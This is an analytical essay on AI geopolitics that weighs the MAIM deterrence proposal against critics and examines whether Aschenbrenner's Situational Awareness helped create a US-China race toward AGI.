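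*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects a Manhattan Project for AGI because China would not wait for the US to finish it. It argues that satellites would spot the data center and missiles could reach it. Many of the best researchers are Chinese nationals, so the project would have to employ many of them. Burying the data center would make it take three to five times as long to build and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and China could still sabotage it during construction.

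Their alternative is a standoff that they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, in which no country tries to dominate the others with AI because it expects them to disable the attempt. They set out a ladder of responses:

1. Spying on the developer's staff and messages.
2. Covert sabotage, such as quietly spoiling a training run or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them.
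4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff already exists, but that governments have to maintain it. They want each side to know what the other will not tolerate. They also want data centers built far from cities, and inspections that help rivals tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. Neither side, in their view, should try to make its data centers invulnerable. The precedent is the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers limited missile defenses and so kept themselves open to retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the standoff will eventually give way to a slow intelligence recursion under international supervision, with the benefits shared.

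Critics doubt that anyone could see the forbidden step in time. *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that AI will take over research gradually, through advances that each look too minor to justify an attack. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built soon to cause human extinction by default. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also warns that rivals can't reliably observe each other's progress. METR's experience in 2026 supports this. It needed 11 weeks inside Anthropic to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's work, and its estimate still had wide error bars. A foreign spy agency would have to make the same judgment without Anthropic's help.

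Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja reply to several critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that a threat can work without a precise line. They note that American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, and no rival has taken down the US power grid to test where the line is. That is a fair point about deliberate attacks, but a company that steadily automates its research might cross a vague line without noticing.

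MIRI also argues that sabotage would only delay a project. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games that the MIRI author took part in, the United States and China constantly sabotaged each other, but neither side's project stopped. Katzke and Futerman cite a different game, in which countries that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. All these games are weak evidence about real governments, because the players decide what happens. But a delay might be enough to remove a country's advantage. If China is three months behind, delaying the American project by three months would erase its lead.

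The most serious objection is that a country giving up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) make this argument in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival, because it makes the rival spend money on protection and choose less alarming methods. But a threat that does only this may not deter a government that expects to rule the world if it succeeds. To deter that government, the other side would have to threaten something worse than sabotage, which would raise the risk of war.

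Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that China would dare to carry out the threat. The 2018 American nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, and China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. The United States could also refuse to give in, protect its data centers, hide its progress and threaten massive retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja say that many such complaints apply to any race to superintelligence, with or without their proposal. That is true of the danger of attacks based on bad intelligence, but if Wildeford and Delaney are right that China would be too frightened to attack, a Manhattan Project would be safer than Hendrycks and colleagues claim.

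Two of the RAND critics have since proposed alternatives. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr prefers mutual restraint and reassurance to threats. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the American AI industry more resilient, so that the country would have less to fear if a rival reached AGI first. Their strategy is nearly the opposite of leaving data centers exposed. If it worked, it would reduce the pressure to race, but a rival might see hardened data centers as preparation for a bid for dominance.

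### Whether a government would spend its lead on safety

Supporters of a national project can answer the worry about losing control by arguing that a large lead would let a country slow down at the dangerous moment, which it couldn't do in a close race. Aschenbrenner writes that a lead of one or two years leaves room to get safety right, while a lead of a month or two leaves very little. He is right that a lead makes it possible to slow down, but a government that believes it is racing for survival might not do so.

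Suppose American officials think they are 12 months ahead of China, but see a 25 percent chance that they are only three months ahead because China has a secret project or has stolen a model. A six-month pause would cut the risk of losing control from 20 percent to 10 percent, but it would also create a 25 percent chance that China overtakes them. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they won't pause. They would pause only if they thought the chance of being overtaken was below 10 percent. Michael Kuiken's argument for the USCC proposal, that China could surprise everyone at any time, would make it very hard for them to believe the chance is that low.

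Hendrycks and colleagues also expect a race to discourage caution. Testing safeguards uses computing power that could otherwise speed up development, and officials afraid of falling behind might accept a double-digit chance of losing control. For comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton thought the first atomic test should go ahead only if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was below three in a million.

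*The Manhattan Trap* raises another problem with racing. A lead long enough to allow time for safety work is also long enough to frighten a rival into attacking. If the lead is so short that the rival still hopes to catch up, there is no time for that work.

The Trump administration asked AI companies to pause their encryption research even though it sees itself in a race with China, which is some evidence that a government can pause work during a race. But the request covered only one line of research, and stopping the main project because of a bad safety test result would be much harder. A promise to use the lead to pause would be more believable if the government decided beforehand what evidence would trigger a pause, how long it would last and who could order it.

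Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, assess a US national project for MIRI and call it unacceptably dangerous. Researchers have to move slowly both to notice safety problems and to solve them, so a project in a hurry will solve only the easy ones. Barnett and Scher rate it against three other scenarios:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
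|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

They list seven ways for a national project to fail. The United States might lose its lead, let dangerous AI spread to terrorists, start a war, hit a technical limit, lose control of the AI, fail to turn it into a decisive advantage, or fall to an authoritarian power grab. Any one of these would be enough. If the project had a 90 percent chance of avoiding each, given that it had avoided the ones before, it would succeed with probability

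0.9⁷ = 0.48.

The table makes the halt look better than it should. The halt's low ratings assume it is already in place, which Barnett and Scher admit would be difficult to achieve, while the project's ratings include the risks of attempting it. The ratings are also judgments by people who consider loss of control the default outcome. Someone less worried about that would still have to address the high ratings for war and a lasting bad regime.

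Barnett and Scher do see some value in centralization. If a government had already merged the leading developers, it would have fewer to stop, and the merged project could switch to designing the technology that enforces a halt. They recognize that the project's leaders might have to give up power to make that switch.

### What mutual restraint would require

Countries rarely agree on arms control, even though arms races are expensive. Katzke and Futerman cite the common explanation that inspections thorough enough to catch cheating often expose military secrets. They think a ban on military AI would fail for this reason, since the same systems do civilian and military work. A ban on building superintelligence looks easier to them, because superintelligence would require unusually large data centers and no part of the economy depends on it yet. Countries could also keep the chips that train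 new models away from those that run military AI, so that inspectors never had to see the military ones.

Proposals for checking whether rivals follow rules on AI development would combine satellite images and electricity records with outside auditors, whistleblowers and controls built into chips. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest chips that report their location, and AI inspectors that examine a rival's code and report only whether it breaks the rules. Much of this is still at an early stage. Barnett and Scher leave open, among other questions, which chips inspectors would need to watch and whether they could detect a training run from the nearby power grid.

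Spotting a superintelligence project has probably become harder since 2024, because heavy spending by the big cloud companies has made enormous AI data centers common. An intelligence recursion would also consist largely of running many copies of a finished model, which is what a company does when it serves customers. To tell the two apart, inspectors would have to know what the copies were working on, which a company would want to keep secret.

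If restraint is far better than racing for both countries, they can accept weak verification, as the 11 percent figure suggests. They might begin with the talks AI Frontiers proposes between American and Chinese officials and technical experts, and build confidence as each sees the other comply. If either government thinks racing is only slightly worse than restraint, inspections have to be nearly perfect, and current methods aren't good enough.

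### How faster progress changes the choice

Faster progress makes winning more valuable, because a short lead in time becomes a larger lead in capability. In the model above, restraint becomes the better choice at a 40 percent chance of disaster if winning is worth 10, but at 60 percent if winning is worth 15. Faster progress also makes disaster more likely, since researchers have less time to keep the AI under control. Faster progress could therefore push the two countries toward either game, depending on which effect is larger.

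It also makes losing more frightening. In the trust dilemma above, if officials rate domination by a rival at −5 instead of 0, the confidence each country needs in the other rises from 50 to 60 percent.

Faster progress makes sabotage harder to time. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections a recursion takes months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act, but MIRI worries that it could be too fast for them to respond. A country that needs three months to confirm what it has seen and respond can stop a recursion that lasts a year, but not one that lasts six weeks. If it expects six weeks, it has to act earlier and on weaker evidence. MIRI would therefore draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering many of them in one place. Inspectors can see those activities, but countries would have to give up some of the benefits of ordinary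 AI.

Agreements suffer most. Suppose a treaty limits how much computing power anyone may use to train a model. At half an order of magnitude of algorithmic progress a year, a developer needs only a tenth as much computing power for the same result after two years, so negotiators would have to lower the limit tenfold every two years. At ten times that pace, they would have to do it every

24 ÷ 10 = 2.4 months.

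No treaty process works fast enough to keep up with an intelligence explosion, so the two governments would need to agree before it began on rules that either prevented it or tightened automatically.

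## Whether such writing fuels the race, and how its defenders reply

In July 2024, a month after *Situational Awareness* came out, Gideon Futerman, who later co-wrote *The Manhattan Trap*, argued that the essays were helping to create the race they described. Aschenbrenner calls his main claim descriptive, but Futerman called it performative, meaning that making the claim helps to make it true. A government starts a crash program only after somebody convinces it that the nation's survival is at stake, and Futerman saw the essays as an attempt to do that.

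Futerman wants governments to treat superintelligence as a threat to survival, but he objects that Aschenbrenner asks them to protect the United States rather than humanity. Treating AI as a threat to humanity gives the United States and China a reason to hold back together, while treating China as a threat to the United States gives each country a reason to speed up, even if the other hasn't started.

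Futerman counts 31 mentions of national security in the essays and six of humanity. Of seven uses of the word "existential", he finds one that clearly refers to the risk AGI poses to humanity and three that refer to a race with China. Word counts are crude evidence, and Aschenbrenner also writes at length about losing control of AI. But he worries most about China or another adversary stealing a model, so Futerman seems right about Aschenbrenner's priorities.

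### Securitization and Nathan Sears's cases

Futerman's argument comes from securitization theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in 1998. As *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) summarizes it, security is a status people give an issue, not an objective condition. Someone with authority presents the issue as a threat to survival that requires extraordinary measures. If the relevant audience agrees, measures that would normally be unthinkable become acceptable.

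Futerman gives the example of a country that builds a coal plant near its border, whose smoke kills ten of its neighbor's citizens a year. Nobody expects the neighbor to bomb the plant, but if the same country fired a missile that killed five people, the neighbor might bomb the launch site. The number of deaths can't explain the difference, and framing explains only part of it, because a missile also shows hostile intent and may be the first of many. The theory is most useful when the facts are unclear enough to fit more than one framing, as they were for AGI in 2024.

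The political scientist Nathan Sears applied the theory to dangers that could destroy civilization. His doctoral thesis, which Futerman dates to 2023, examines ten attempts to make the great powers treat something as a threat to all of humanity. Sears called this macrosecuritization. Four succeeded at least in part: those on nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, nuclear winter and the ozone hole. The failures included climate change, biodiversity loss and AI. Sears found that in the failed attempts, a story about national survival had prevailed over one about the survival of humanity.

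Of the failed attempts at international control, the one over atomic energy is most like the case of AGI. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control dangerous atomic work everywhere. The Americans already had the bomb, and the Soviets would not agree to stop building one until the Americans gave theirs up. Many atomic scientists argued for international control, but officials who cared more about the balance of power outmaneuvered them. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

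Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, look for the explanation in the international system. They argue that policymakers in a world of separate states tend to "eternalize" global threats, which seems to mean accepting them as permanent. If they are right, better rhetoric might not have saved the Baruch Plan, and Aschenbrenner's choice of words matters less than Futerman thinks.

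The recovery of the ozone layer is the clearest success. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying it. In *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path*, Rockström, González and Zaelke (2025) call the layer the only planetary system that people have endangered and then brought back toward health. They credit scientists, consumer boycotts, public policy and technical innovation.

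Even in this case, the fight inside the Reagan administration was largely between two kinds of American nationalism, not between nation and humanity. The kind that favored regulation beat the kind that opposed it. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, similarly argues, about nuclear weapons, that the security of the nation and of humanity are often intertwined, because no state survives the collapse of civilization. An official could therefore favor restraint on AI for purely American reasons, as *The Manhattan Trap* recommends.

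Ozone was also an easier problem, since nobody expected refrigerants to give a country global dominance. Governments may find it easy to talk about humanity when cooperation requires little sacrifice. In that case, such language would accompany successful cooperation without causing it.

Futerman wrote in his critique that national framing is dangerous "definitionally" if it leads to macrosecuritization failure, which Sears defines as a failure to get states to respond well enough to reduce the danger. One reader objected that nobody can prove a fact about the world by definition. Futerman admitted that he had worded the point badly and said the real question was whether national framing causes such failure.

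Answering that question would require recording separately which story prevailed and whether the danger shrank. There are only ten cases, so even one doubtful case matters. Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, asks whether the treaty banning biological weapons should count as a success, because the Soviet Union cheated and ran the largest biological weapons program in history. On that reading, the great powers accepted the story about humanity, but the danger still grew.

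Appeals to protect humanity carry their own risks, and a world authority strong enough to stop superintelligence would also need oversight. Belfield notes that securitization of any kind can justify illegitimate or counterproductive policies. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask whether a policy of protecting humanity would safeguard it or only globalize power.

Sears had already listed AI among the failures before Aschenbrenner published his essays. If Sears was right, the national story was already prevailing by then, so the essays can't have been the cause.

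### A race the Commission did not document

On November 19, 2024, the USCC recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. Commissioner Jacob Helberg had told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI. Garrison Lovely's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published in Obsolete the same day, objects that the Commission cited nothing to support Helberg's claim. Lovely reports finding only a handful of mentions of AGI in the Commission's 793 pages, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. The Commission also described OpenAI, a company, as a model and referred to ChatGPT-3, a product that never existed.

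One reader replied that the technical errors were irrelevant, since someone can get a product's name wrong and still be right that AGI would be a very big deal. The reader also thought the 2017 Chinese plan Lovely had quoted was useless for guessing what Beijing privately wanted in 2024. Lovely answered that if the Commission couldn't find evidence of a Chinese race, that was fairly convincing evidence that there wasn't one.

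How convincing it is depends on how hard the Commission looked. Say someone thought beforehand that there was a 30 percent chance of a Chinese race to AGI. If a real race would have left some trace in the report half the time, finding no trace lowers the chance to

(0.3 × 0.5) ÷ (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7) = 0.18.

If the Commission hardly looked for evidence that China was racing, and would have missed a real race nine times out of ten, the chance that China was racing falls only to 28 percent. Lovely found very little analysis of China's intentions in the report, which suggests that the Commission hardly looked. The Commission did recommend a race without showing that any other country was racing, but the lack of evidence in its report is only a weak reason to think China wasn't. Lovely was careful not to claim that China definitely wasn't racing.

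Lovely compares the episode to the "missile gap". In the late 1950s, defense officials and hawkish politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The claim helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and justified a huge military buildup. New intelligence then showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles, while the Americans had dozens.

The missile gap shows how expensive a mistake about a rival can be, but that mistake was about how many missiles the Soviet Union had, whereas the doubtful claim about China concerns its government's intentions. China's AI models are public, and by December 2026 the best of them was about three months behind the best publicly available American models.

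The fear of a German atomic bomb is a closer comparison, because it was also about a rival's intentions. Gwern Branwen, whose comment Lovely added to the article, argues that the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have reconsidered its purpose once it became obvious that neither Germany nor Japan had a real rival project. A supporter could correctly answer that the Soviet Union turned out to be a real rival, but the American bomb gave the Soviets a much stronger reason to want one, and spies passed them American secrets to build it with.

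### What a winner would do next

Branwen also asked what the United States would do after winning. Suppose it reaches AGI a year before China and shows it off. China's leaders realize their mistake, declare a national emergency and start a crash program of their own, now knowing that AGI is possible. The United States could then hack Chinese AI projects on a massive scale, ask the United Nations to ban them and bomb those that continue, or sell China a license. It could also enjoy a year of rapid growth until China catches up.

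Branwen thinks supporters of a race haven't chosen among these options. Asking the AGI for a plan doesn't solve the problem either, because the government may not be willing to carry it out. For example, the United States could have kept its nuclear monopoly in the late 1940s by destroying Moscow, but it was never going to do so.

Branwen's question is partly unfair to Aschenbrenner, who does say what comes next. In the chapter *The Project* of Situational Awareness, he wants to use superintelligence first for defense against hackers, drones and engineered diseases. The United States would then organize a nonproliferation system and, if necessary, enforce it. But he is vague about what happens if a nuclear-armed China refuses to join, which is the case Branwen is asking about.

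*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* takes no position on whether the project should exist. In it, Hastings-Woodhouse says the project's leaders need a plan for using a decisive advantage without violence, without taking away their adversaries' sovereignty and without provoking retaliation. She treats this as an unsolved problem and thinks it may have no solution, in which case the project should turn to diplomacy. A government should find out whether a solution exists before it joins the race, since it has little reason to run the risks of racing if it has no acceptable way to use a victory.

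### Replies to the charge

Aschenbrenner answered some of this criticism before anyone had made it. His most important answer is that the national security state will take over AGI "whether we like it or not". If this is true, an essay saying so does no harm and gives people time to prepare.

Aschenbrenner's own evidence partly undermines the defence that he is only forecasting a government project. He reports that when he described the project to friends in San Francisco, most were surprised because they had never considered it, but then found it obvious. He takes this as a sign that the project is coming, but it is equally good evidence that hearing about the project changes what people expect. A forecast that a bank will fail can cause the failure if enough depositors believe it. Aschenbrenner's forecast could similarly help bring about the project, because what governments do about AGI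 depends on what they believe about it.

Some defenders reply that the race was already under way. Harris and Harris write that people in the Silicon Valley AI scene had been discussing a superintelligence project for years. The best support for this reply comes from critics of the race. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) were already warning in *An AI race for strategic advantage* that race rhetoric could encourage developers to cut corners and make conflict more likely. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a May 2026 article based on research with Ó hÉigeartaigh, traces American fears of losing to China back to 2017. The New Yorker reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials that year about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that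 this was a sales pitch.

This reply is a strong defense against the charge that such writing started the race, but the writing could still be making the race worse.

Another critic agreed with many of Aschenbrenner's forecasts but thought the essays seemed designed to make their story about the future come true. The critic pointed to their repeated suggestion that a small, clever inner circle already knew what was coming. A reader replied that these were factual claims and that there is nothing wrong with making them if they are true. The critic compared making them to a trading firm answering questions about its finances by saying how smart its engineers are, which may be true but discourages the listener from checking.

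Saying the claims are true is a good defense of those about algorithms and chips, whose truth doesn't depend on who believes them. It is a weaker defense of the claim that China will race, which could become true because Americans say it. People who care about the truth also sometimes keep quiet. The physicist Leo Szilard, one of Aschenbrenner's role models, begged colleagues to keep atomic research secret.

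One defence of Aschenbrenner's proposal is that the alternatives are not politically feasible. In July 2024, a reader told Futerman that Donald Trump looked likely to win the election, and that his running mate, JD Vance, seemed to regard AI safety as a left-wing cause. The reader suggested that national security officials might be the only people Republicans would listen to, and asked what the alternative to Aschenbrenner's proposal was if neither a pause nor an agreement to protect humanity was likely. Futerman answered that pessimism about the safer strategy is no reason to adopt the most dangerous one. He said that better cybersecurity and protection for model weights could be achieved through ordinary politics. He also thought an agreement might be quicker than people assumed, since governments drew up and negotiated the Baruch Plan in about a year.

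The events of 2026 support this reader more than Futerman's theory would suggest. Futerman expected national security framing to speed up AI development. Instead, security worries led the Trump administration to force Anthropic to withdraw two models and to ask several companies to pause research on encryption. Futerman allowed for an exception if officials came to see the AI itself as the threat. That partly describes what happened, though they also feared that China would steal the work. Treating AI as a security matter can produce restraint, at least toward particular dangerous abilities, but nobody has yet shown that it can restrain the main effort to build AGI.

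Aschenbrenner anticipated the worry about an arms race in the same chapter. Under his plan, an alliance of democracies would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with other countries that gave up their own projects and accepted safety rules. It would also promise not to use superintelligence offensively against them. He hopes the offer "reduces the incentives for arms races and proliferation".

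Futerman accepts that Aschenbrenner means to protect more than the United States. He compares this to the Cold War, when each side believed its system would benefit everyone and both still behaved like rival nations. The offer would also be hard for China to trust, because China would have to give up its own project first and then rely on a promise from a country that could break it without fear of punishment. A binding commitment made while the two sides were still roughly equal would be more believable.

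The offer to share the results also had less influence than the rest of the plan. Five months later, the Commission asked Congress to race to AGI and give AI companies priority for supplies, but it didn't propose sharing the results. An author can't control which parts of an essay officials adopt, but a commission set up to watch China could be expected to prefer the race.

### Did the essays move Washington?

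Influential people read the essays. Ivanka Trump shared them online, and one observer of the Commission's report later thought this might have mattered more than the report, given how much Donald Trump relies on personal loyalty. Harris and Harris call the essays an "influential manifesto", but essays can be widely read without changing what a government does.

The Commission's recommendation is the most likely case of influence. It came less than six months after the essays and used the same comparison. But Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed it, didn't mention Aschenbrenner in the published excerpts of his interview with Axios (2025).

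Online, some people in the AI safety community blamed themselves. One commenter in the discussion *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024) wrote "we contributed to this", but added that "the background work predates Leopold's involvement", without saying which work. Another asked whether the community could be responsible for how Aschenbrenner chose to write. These comments don't show what the commissioners had read. The commissioners' drafts and emails from before June 2024 would be much better evidence.

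American policy toward China had already hardened. Transformer describes a 2021 national security commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, that called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI. In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. Some of its officials came to believe after the release of ChatGPT that whoever reached AGI first would gain lasting dominance. Transformer treats *Situational Awareness* as one of several widely read arguments for this view, alongside an essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. (Transformer discloses that its main funder also supported some of the organizations that shaped Biden's policy.)

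The Trump administration adopted the language of a race and even of a Manhattan Project, as Energy Secretary Chris Wright did in March 2025. But several of its officials rejected the argument for such a project. White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, quoted in Transformer, dismissed talk of AGI arriving soon as harmful and "effectively proven wrong." David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, defined winning as having the world run on American technology. That goal favors selling chips abroad, which Aschenbrenner would restrict. In September 2026, Trump was still declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Rendall and colleagues report, but he had not started a project to build AGI.

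The essays probably made the idea of a Manhattan Project more familiar, but there is little sign that they changed what the executive branch did. Companies had more obvious reasons than the essayists to promote the race, and more money to do it with. When OpenAI advised the administration on its AI Action Plan, it invoked China in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules. If talk of a race speeds up AI by weakening regulation, this kind of lobbying is a more direct cause than an essay.

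### Did Washington move Beijing?

For the essays to have caused an international race, China would have to be in one. China's government has published a good deal about its plans for AI:

- **July 2017:** The State Council set the goal of making China the world's primary AI innovation center by 2030.
- **April 2025:** President Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI was a "strategic technology" and urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He also warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges."
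- **AI Plus:** China's main national AI strategy is about spreading AI through existing industries. Transformer notes that it mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence.
- **March 2026:** The 15th Five-Year Plan says China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", without committing to any of them.

China appears to want to lead in AI without betting everything on AGI. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reached a similar view after a meeting of experts, who warned against describing the competition as a simple or symmetric race. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* adds that China treats AI threats mainly as matters of social stability and national development. This is also a form of securitization, but it favors domestic control over rushing to build a superweapon.

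A secret program wouldn't appear in public documents, but its spending and computing power would be harder to hide. Transformer finds no move by the Chinese government to centralize computing power, which a state-led AGI project would need. The Chinese developer Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. But *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a larger Chinese figure, a Bank of China announcement of 1 trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) in AI investment. That is about a fifth of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together planned to invest in 2026 alone, and neither sum is necessarily for AGI.

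The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. The claim that China isn't racing therefore describes its government better than it describes every Chinese company, and the same could have been said of the United States in 2023.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge goes furthest. *The three main doctrines* quotes him as saying that the story of a US-China race for dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". He argues that its strongest versions are promoted almost only in the West, often by people who benefit from it. He sees the actual race to AGI as mostly between American companies, a claim he repeats in the headline of *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*. Much of the literature that rejects the race story relies on him, including Transformer's article and part of Rendall and colleagues'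 account. But the finding is more credible because Luong, writing for the Commission that had called for the race, also found that China was pursuing something different.

Scarcity could also explain China's restraint. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that betting on enormous training runs wouldn't make sense for Chinese labs, because they have fewer advanced chips and less money. If so, China might race once it had more of both. Trump's December 2025 decision to allow sales of advanced Nvidia chips to China partly tests this. If China puts large numbers of these chips into one or two training clusters, scarcity was probably holding it back. If it spreads them among factories and hospitals, the published strategy is probably sincere.

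Branwen relays a third possibility from Steve Hsu, a longtime China hawk who had recently visited Shanghai and Beijing. Hsu found no interest in an AI arms race there, partly because people were confident that China could copy any important breakthrough and sell it more cheaply. An American crash program might not frighten people who think this way, though a successful one might if they concluded that they could no longer catch up later.

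The best direct evidence that American rhetoric affects Chinese politics is an anecdote. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens with the claim that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Race talk could plausibly do harm this way, by weakening the people in a rival country who want restraint. But the remark was about an official plan rather than the kind of writing discussed here, and one remark doesn't show that Chinese policy changed.

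The critics' claims are consistent only if most of the damage is still to come, because if China isn't racing, the essays can't yet have made it race. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence" and that the United States should avoid provoking it. *Against racing to AGI* likewise distinguishes race rhetoric, which had grown, from an actual race, which in its view had not begun.

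### Causing, hastening or describing a race

Without *Situational Awareness*, Washington would still have had the chip controls, the companies' lobbying and Amodei's essay. DeepSeek's R1 model would still have come as a shock in January 2025 and led to new calls for deregulation. Any of these could have encouraged the same talk of a race. The phrase "Manhattan Project" would probably still have appeared, since Altman had reportedly used it seven years earlier. The essays' most distinctive contribution was to combine a short timetable, a decisive lead and a state project in one readable argument, which someone else might have taken another year or two to do.

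That doesn't make any one writer's effect zero. Suppose an essay raises the chance of a race by only one percentage point, and a race adds 40 percentage points to the chance of disaster. The essay then adds

0.01 × 0.40 = 0.004,

or one chance in 250, which is enormous for something a person can write in a few months. The same arithmetic applies to benefits. If Aschenbrenner's warnings about poor security made the theft of a dangerous model one percentage point less likely, that would count in his favor, and nobody has measured either effect.

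The three possibilities would leave different traces:

| | Without the writing | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| **Causing a race** | No race | Officials who had opposed a crash program change their minds after reading it, and no other event explains the change |
| **Hastening a race** | The same race, but later | Plans and budgets that already existed move forward soon after publication |
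| **Describing a race** | The same race at the same time | Drafts from before publication contain the same plans, and officials who never read it make the same choices |

The useful American records would be the Commission's early drafts, briefings to members of Congress, and officials' accounts of what persuaded them. The useful Chinese records would be internal assessments of American intentions, and spending decisions dated precisely enough to compare with events. A jump in Chinese spending soon after October 2022 would suggest a response to the chip controls, while one soon after the Commission's report would suggest a response to American race talk. A jump in early 2025 would be hard to interpret, because DeepSeek's success, Trump's return and the Commission's report all came within about two months.

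The public evidence so far best fits the view that such writing described the American chip controls rather than prompted them, since the controls came first. The evidence does not rule out that the writing somewhat hastened the idea of a state project. That would matter a great deal if Aschenbrenner is right about speed. He thinks a few months' lead could decide a war, so on his own premises, writing that prompted China to start six months earlier could eliminate the United States' advantage.

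A Chinese AGI project would not by itself settle whether such writing fuels the race. Aschenbrenner expects that by the time Washington becomes alarmed, China will probably have "taken notice and launched a formidable AGI effort". A launch in 2027 would fit both his prediction and his critics' claim that he helped to provoke it. Both could be right, and judging how much each explains would require a record of who persuaded whom, and when.
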